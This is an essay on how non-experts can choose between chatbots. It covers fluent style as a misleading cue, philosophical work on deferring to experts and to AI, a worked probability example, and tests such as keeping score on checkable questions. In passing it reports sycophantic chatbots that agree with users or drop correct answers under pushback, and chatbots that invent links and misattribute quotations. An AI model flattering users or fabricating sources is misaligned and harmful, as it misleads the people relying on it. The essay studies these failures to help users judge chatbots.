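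People who talk like physicists usually know some physics. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, explains this with Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between interactional expertise, which is proficiency in the language of a subject, and contributory expertise, which is the ability to do work in it. Someone can speak the language glibly and know little else, but most people learn some of the content while they are learning to talk about it. A reader can therefore treat fluent use of jargon as a sign of knowledge.

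Magnus argues that chatbots break this connection because they learn to write like experts from the experts' own text. Several experiments described earlier support his argument. Researchers gave small models ChatGPT's manner without most of its knowledge, and changing GPT-5.4-mini's instructions raised or lowered its agreeableness while its scores on ordinary test questions stayed about the same.

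He also makes a bolder claim, that a chatbot has a model of how people talk but not of the world they talk about, and so produces sentences without regard to whether they are true. He imagines training a chatbot on everything people have written about chess. It might play decently, but it would occasionally make an illegal move or tell an anecdote about Bobby Fischer instead of moving. He considers a counterexample in which researchers trained a language model on records of the board game Othello and found evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. He replies that this model was trained only on Othello games, whereas a chatbot is also trained on text about Shakespeare's *Othello* and many other subjects that could lead to errors.

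That reply is a good reason to expect occasional strange mistakes, but not to think that a chatbot's answers have no connection to the truth. The case for that view has weakened since Magnus collected his examples from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. Developers now train systems on problems where only a correct answer earns a reward, and many chatbots can search the web. His point about style still holds, because a system can become more accurate while sounding just as expert as before.

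A human expert answering a question beyond their expertise may hesitate, express doubt or give inconsistent reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that AI systems lack these failure markers, which makes their mistakes harder to detect than a person's. This is too sweeping for chatbots, since they sometimes hedge, and a few participants in Si and colleagues' experiment caught GPT-3.5 contradicting itself.

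The results of Steyvers and colleagues support the view that a model's internal probabilities can indicate a likely mistake that its wording doesn't convey. In CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), a research centre at Columbia University's journalism school reports finding in its own tests that AI systems may sound certain when they are wrong and tentative when they are right. A reader who took hedging as a sign of error would then reject correct answers.

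These findings do not show that polish misleads people choosing among the AI systems now available. Researchers can make a weak system sound strong, but the weak systems on the market may still sound worse than the good ones. Polish could then still be a useful cue, just as a person wearing a white coat on a hospital ward usually has medical training, even though anyone can buy the coat.

Most of the experiments varied the style of a single system's answers, so they test whether polish helps a reader tell that system's right answers from its wrong ones. Someone choosing an adviser needs to know how often the more polished of two systems is also the more accurate, and the answer to that could be quite different. A company that can afford to improve its system's accuracy can also afford to improve its prose, and a system that can work out an answer is better placed to explain it clearly. The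 French arena votes are weak evidence that more polished systems tend to be more accurate, since removing the influence of style made the ranking agree slightly less well with benchmarks.

Fluency could also become uninformative rather than misleading. If training on human ratings makes all the leading systems about equally fluent, the remaining differences in fluency will reflect each company's taste more than its system's accuracy.

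### How far lay judges can correct for style

Telling people to ignore style does not seem to be enough, since asking Wu and Aji's crowd raters to judge accuracy separately did little to help them. Even readers who managed to ignore an answer's length, tone and layout would have to judge it by its content, which they cannot assess.

Lay judges still did somewhat better than chance in most of the experiments, and much better when they received feedback or could rely on the quotations in front of them. Individual judges also differ, which average results don't show.

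Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, argue that philosophers following Goldman have closely examined the varieties of expert but assumed that all novices are competent and unbiased. For evidence of how real novices behave, they draw on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's review of research on how people assess what others tell them. People compare a message with what they already believe and consider the arguments for it. They also consider whether the source had access to the relevant information, has been right before, has majority support and has a reason to be careful. This list closely resembles the five sources of evidence that Goldman recommends novices use, though Mercier is describing what people already do.

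People already do roughly what Goldman recommends, but some do it badly. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo call a novice competent if her assessments of expert advice tend to be accurate. Other novices misjudge the content of a message, its source or both. This can happen because they are overconfident and give too much weight to their own beliefs, but the cause can also be external. For example, the tobacco industry spent heavily on persuading laypeople that scientists were still divided over lung cancer, so even someone who sensibly wanted to follow the majority of experts would have had trouble finding out what most of them thought.

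These differences affect which features of a chatbot's answer are most dangerous to each reader. For an overconfident reader, the greatest danger is an agreeable system, because she will take its agreement as a sign of good judgement. Someone who struggles with arguments but is careful about sources could do well with a system that cites official pages, if she opens them. Another reader may follow an argument closely and then reject it because she dislikes the company that made the chatbot.

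The classification is theoretical, and it is hard to apply to oneself. An overconfident novice is unlikely to realise that she is one.

Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo also describe a difficulty that experts face and chatbots mostly avoid. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies had to tell a varied public about masks. A simple message risked annoying people who understood the evidence, a detailed one would lose people who did not, and issuing both at once would have made an agency look inconsistent. A chatbot can give a simple explanation to one user and a technical one to the next, and neither sees what the other received. A reader who finds a public message pitched exactly right at least learns something about whom the experts were addressing, but a good fit from a chatbot may show only that the system has adapted to her.

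### Choices that do no harm

A bad method of choosing between chatbots matters only when it leads to a worse result. If both give the correct answer, a user who picks the tidier answer loses nothing and has a more pleasant read. If both are wrong, no method of choosing between them would have given her a correct answer.

Some people also knowingly accept a risk of error. CJR describes interviews by Northwestern University researchers with 20 people who used AI to get the news. All 20 preferred it to going directly to a news publisher, though one of the researchers said they knew the answers were not perfect. They found AI more convenient and thought it less biased. Many news sites are also full of advertisements and paywalls. The interviewees still went to established outlets for deeper research and for stories where a mistake would matter. A separate set of 53 interviews had similar results.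 Neither sample is large enough to represent news readers in general, and the interviewees were comparing chatbots with news sites, not with one another. But people can prefer a convenient answer without believing it is the most accurate.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think that harm occurs even when the answers are accurate. They use "epistemia" for a condition in which an answer's plausibility replaces any evaluation of it. Search engines used to return a list of documents for the user to compare, but a chatbot returns one finished answer, so the user feels that she knows something without having judged it. They argue that better systems make this worse, because people confuse fluency with reliability more easily as systems become more persuasive.

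Quattrociocchi and colleagues' description of how people respond to fluent text agrees with much of the experimental evidence, but it is less convincing as an objection to relying on an accurate system. Relying on an expert means leaving some of the judging to someone else, as a patient does when she takes the dose her doctor prescribes without evaluating the pharmacology. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would answer that the doctor has evaluated it, whereas a language model cannot form, test or revise beliefs. They also hold that a model cannot suspend judgement, although chatbots do decline some questions. But a person choosing an adviser mainly needs to know how often it is right. Marchal and colleagues take this view, and argue that a system can deserve trust without understanding the truth, so long as it tracks the truth reliably.

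The idea of epistemia is more useful as a warning about habits. Someone who always accepts the finished answer never finds out how often those answers are wrong, so she never gets the track record she would need to justify her trust.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates how much a user could lose by going on appearances. Suppose one adviser answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, the other answers 70 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 63 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.7), both are wrong on 3 per cent, and exactly one is right on the other 34 per cent. That 34 per cent is made up of 27 per cent where the better adviser is right and 7 per cent where the worse one is.

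Now suppose that a user consults both every time and picks the answer that looks better. When only one is right, she picks it 60 per cent of the time. This is close to what Steyvers and colleagues found for people reading a model's ordinary explanations, although they compared answers to different questions. Her overall accuracy is

0.63 + 0.60 × 0.34 = 0.834

or 83.4 per cent. If she had ignored appearances and always followed the better adviser, she would have been right 90 per cent of the time. To match that by comparing answers, she would have to pick the right one in 79 per cent of the cases where only one is right (27 out of 34). Few of the untrained judges in the experiments came near that figure.

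She does worse still if she uses appearance once and then stays with the winner. Suppose she compares the advisers on a single question that only one of them got right. She has a 60 per cent chance of picking the right answer, and the right answer has a 79 per cent chance of having come from the better adviser. Taking both ways of ending up with the better adviser together, the probability is

0.60 × 0.79 + 0.40 × 0.21 = 0.56

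which is not much better than tossing a coin.

The table compares these methods with a short test on questions whose answers she can check. She then stays with whichever adviser scored higher, or tosses a coin if they tie.

| How the user chooses | Later questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin each time | 80.0% |
| Stays with the adviser that looked better once | 81.2% |
| Picks the better-looking answer each time | 83.4% |
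| Stays with the winner of a 10-question test | 87.4% |
| Stays with the winner of a 30-question test | 89.5% |
| Always follows the better adviser | 90.0% |

Checking the answers to ten questions is enough for a user to recover more than half of the accuracy she loses by choosing on appearances. The difference between 83.4 and 87.4 per cent is four more correct answers in every hundred, so a test is worthwhile for someone who asks a chatbot something every day or whose mistakes have serious consequences. Someone who asks a few idle questions a month can reasonably skip it.

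Chatbots learn from much of the same text, so their errors probably overlap. In the extreme case, the worse adviser would miss every question that the better one missed, and on 20 per cent of questions only the better one would be right. Picking by appearance would then give the right answer 82 per cent of the time, so overlapping errors slightly increase the accuracy lost by picking this way.

The example also assumes that the user is equally good at recognising the right answer whichever adviser gives it. This is unlikely, because a system's style is fairly steady. If the 70 per cent adviser always wrote the more impressive answers, she might follow it every time and be right only 70 per cent of the time. Comparing more answers would not reveal the problem, since the same style would produce the same impression each time. Checking whether each adviser's answers are correct avoids this problem.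 Luck affects each result, but it tends to even out as she checks more questions.

### Keeping score

Goldman suspected that track records might be the best evidence novices have, and they can compile one from claims they can check later. Someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can still see whether a broken unit starts working after the repair an expert recommended. Goldman adds that novices should compare this with units that nobody repairs, since some faults clear up without help.

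Chatbot users can collect many small results of this kind. They can try the suggested fix for a dishwasher that will not drain, or check whether a spreadsheet formula gives a total they have already worked out by hand. The woman with the tax return could also test both chatbots on tax, using the worked examples that tax authorities publish with answers. She could change the names and amounts so that neither chatbot could simply repeat a memorised example. If the new amounts change the answer, she would have to redo the published calculation herself, so she should choose examples with simple steps.

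How many questions she needs depends on how different the advisers are. With the 90 and 70 per cent advisers and 30 questions each, the standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the gap between their scores, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 30 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 30) = 0.10

or 10 percentage points. The true gap of 20 points is twice that, the usual rough threshold for ruling out luck. In any one test, the gap she sees might well be smaller, but to choose an adviser she needs only to know which is ahead. After 30 questions, the better adviser will be ahead about 97 per cent of the time. After ten, it will be ahead 81 per cent of the time, level 12 per cent and behind 7 per cent. If the advisers were right 90 and 80 per cent of the time, she would need 100 questions to put the gap at two standard errors.

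Questions with many possible answers also make it easier to tell which system knows more, because lucky guesses are much rarer than on yes-or-no questions. Goldman notes that a doctor who picks the right medicine from tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed. Suppose one system knows the answers to 80 per cent of a set of questions, another knows 40 per cent, and both guess the rest. On yes-or-no questions, they would score 90 and 70 per cent, and it would take 30 questions for the gap to reach two standard errors. On questions with so many possible answers that guessing never succeeds, they would score 80 and 40 per cent, and 10 questions would be enough.

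A record of this kind may not distinguish two good systems, because the questions people know the answers to tend to be easy, and both systems may get all of them right. The record can also go out of date. Magnus points out that a company may retrain or adjust a chatbot between conversations, and that a system that stops giving a notorious wrong answer may have improved generally or only on that question. Goldman thinks a verified expert's record can lend some credibility to the people that expert trains, but a chatbot's record is a less safe guide to its next version, as OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025 showed.

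### Asking about a familiar subject

A user can also ask both systems about a field she knows well. A nurse, for example, could ask how to dress a particular kind of wound. She would notice errors and also omissions, which a reader who knows nothing about the subject can hardly ever spot. She might still miss some mistakes, as some of the programmers did when they compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. But she would learn something about each system that she could not learn by comparing answers on a subject she doesn't know, such as tax.

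The difficult step is applying the result to tax. Magnus explains why the method, which he calls calibration, works with most sources. If a book is accurate on everything a reader already knows, it would be a strange coincidence if it became inaccurate exactly where her knowledge ended. But he thinks a chatbot's reliability on one topic is little evidence of its reliability on another, even a closely related one.

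His example is the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a little-discussed idea in the philosophy of science related to a well-known argument about "inductive risk". ChatGPT 3.5 could explain inductive risk well and then get the thesis badly wrong. In one reply it attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the thesis's name is enough to show that the last two are wrong. Someone who knew about inductive risk and tested the chatbot on it would then have wrongly trusted its account of the thesis.

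The system is old, and newer ones may have smaller gaps of this kind. The pattern is still plausible because models learn from text that covers some topics far more than others. A test in a familiar field is therefore most useful when that field is close to the one where the user needs advice and about as obscure. Such a test is also better at showing that a system is unreliable than at showing it can be trusted. For example, a chatbot that invents a drug dosage can state falsehoods without warning, whatever the subject.

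### Objections, opinions and sources

If the two chatbots disagree, the user can paste each one's objections into the other's conversation and see whether either leaves a specific point unanswered. But a fluent system can nearly always produce something that looks like a reply, and a sycophantic one may abandon a correct answer at the first objection.

To tell whether a system is correcting itself or just complying, she could also send each one an objection she knows is bad, such as a claim that she never rented the house out when she has already said she did. If a system accepts this as readily as it accepts its rival's objection, she learns nothing from its agreement. A system that stands firm is not necessarily accurate, since it can defend a mistake just as steadily.

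Marchal and colleagues suggest that AI systems should be able to state the conditions under which their conclusions would no longer hold. Users can already ask chatbots for these conditions. One chatbot might tell the woman that the whole profit would be exempt if she had never let the house, and the other that letting it makes no difference. She would then know that they disagree about the effect of letting the house, and could look up the rule on it. The answers are still unverified claims, and a wrong one could lead her to the wrong rule. Marchal and colleagues also warn that people may ignore a complex explanation, or rely more on a system just because it offers one.

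Besides keeping her own opinion out of the question, she can ask it twice in separate conversations, suggesting once that the whole profit is exempt and once that all of it is taxable. If the system agrees with her both times, she should give its agreement no weight. This tests only whether the answer depends on her suggestion, so an answer that stays the same could still be wrong.

The most direct way to check an AI's answer is to open the sources it cites, but many people don't. In the interviews that CJR describes, some participants scanned the citations for familiar names such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without clicking. One researcher recalled participants reasoning that since they could trust CNN, they could trust what the AI told them. That follows only if CNN published the report and the AI summarised it correctly. In a test by the Columbia research centre, chatbots invented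 links, attributed quotations to the wrong source and sometimes linked to copies of an article instead of the original.

If a link leads nowhere, or the page does not support the claim, even a novice can see something is wrong. If the page does support the claim, she has learned less, because another page may describe an exception to it. Checking sources also takes time, which many people use a chatbot to save. Quattrociocchi and colleagues sensibly recommend that people check more when more is at stake.

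### When two systems disagree

A third chatbot's agreement may add little, because chatbots that have learned from the same web pages may repeat the same mistake. Goldman observes that experts in the same field often share influences even when they have not influenced one another, so each extra opinion adds less than it seems to. Disagreement at least shows that one of the chatbots is wrong, so Magnus is too pessimistic about it when he thinks that someone who consults several chatbots is hardly better off than someone who consults one.

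Lange offers a rule for deciding when to stop relying on a system. A user should normally defer to an AI system that has proved more reliable than she is, while keeping her own evidence in play. She should withhold that deference, or reconsider it, in four situations:

- the question falls outside the field in which the system has proved itself
- the system shows bias or keeps making errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
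- she has relevant evidence that the system has probably not considered

Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for this kind of deference. Those that come close tend to be specialised, such as tools for reading medical scans that have gone through clinical trials and that doctors can overrule.

The woman with the tax return only needs to know that the chatbots disagree to apply the rule. If she has no reason to think one is more reliable than the other, she should defer to neither, however good their explanations are. She still won't know which is right, and she has to file this week, but she can call the tax authority's helpline and ask about depreciation.
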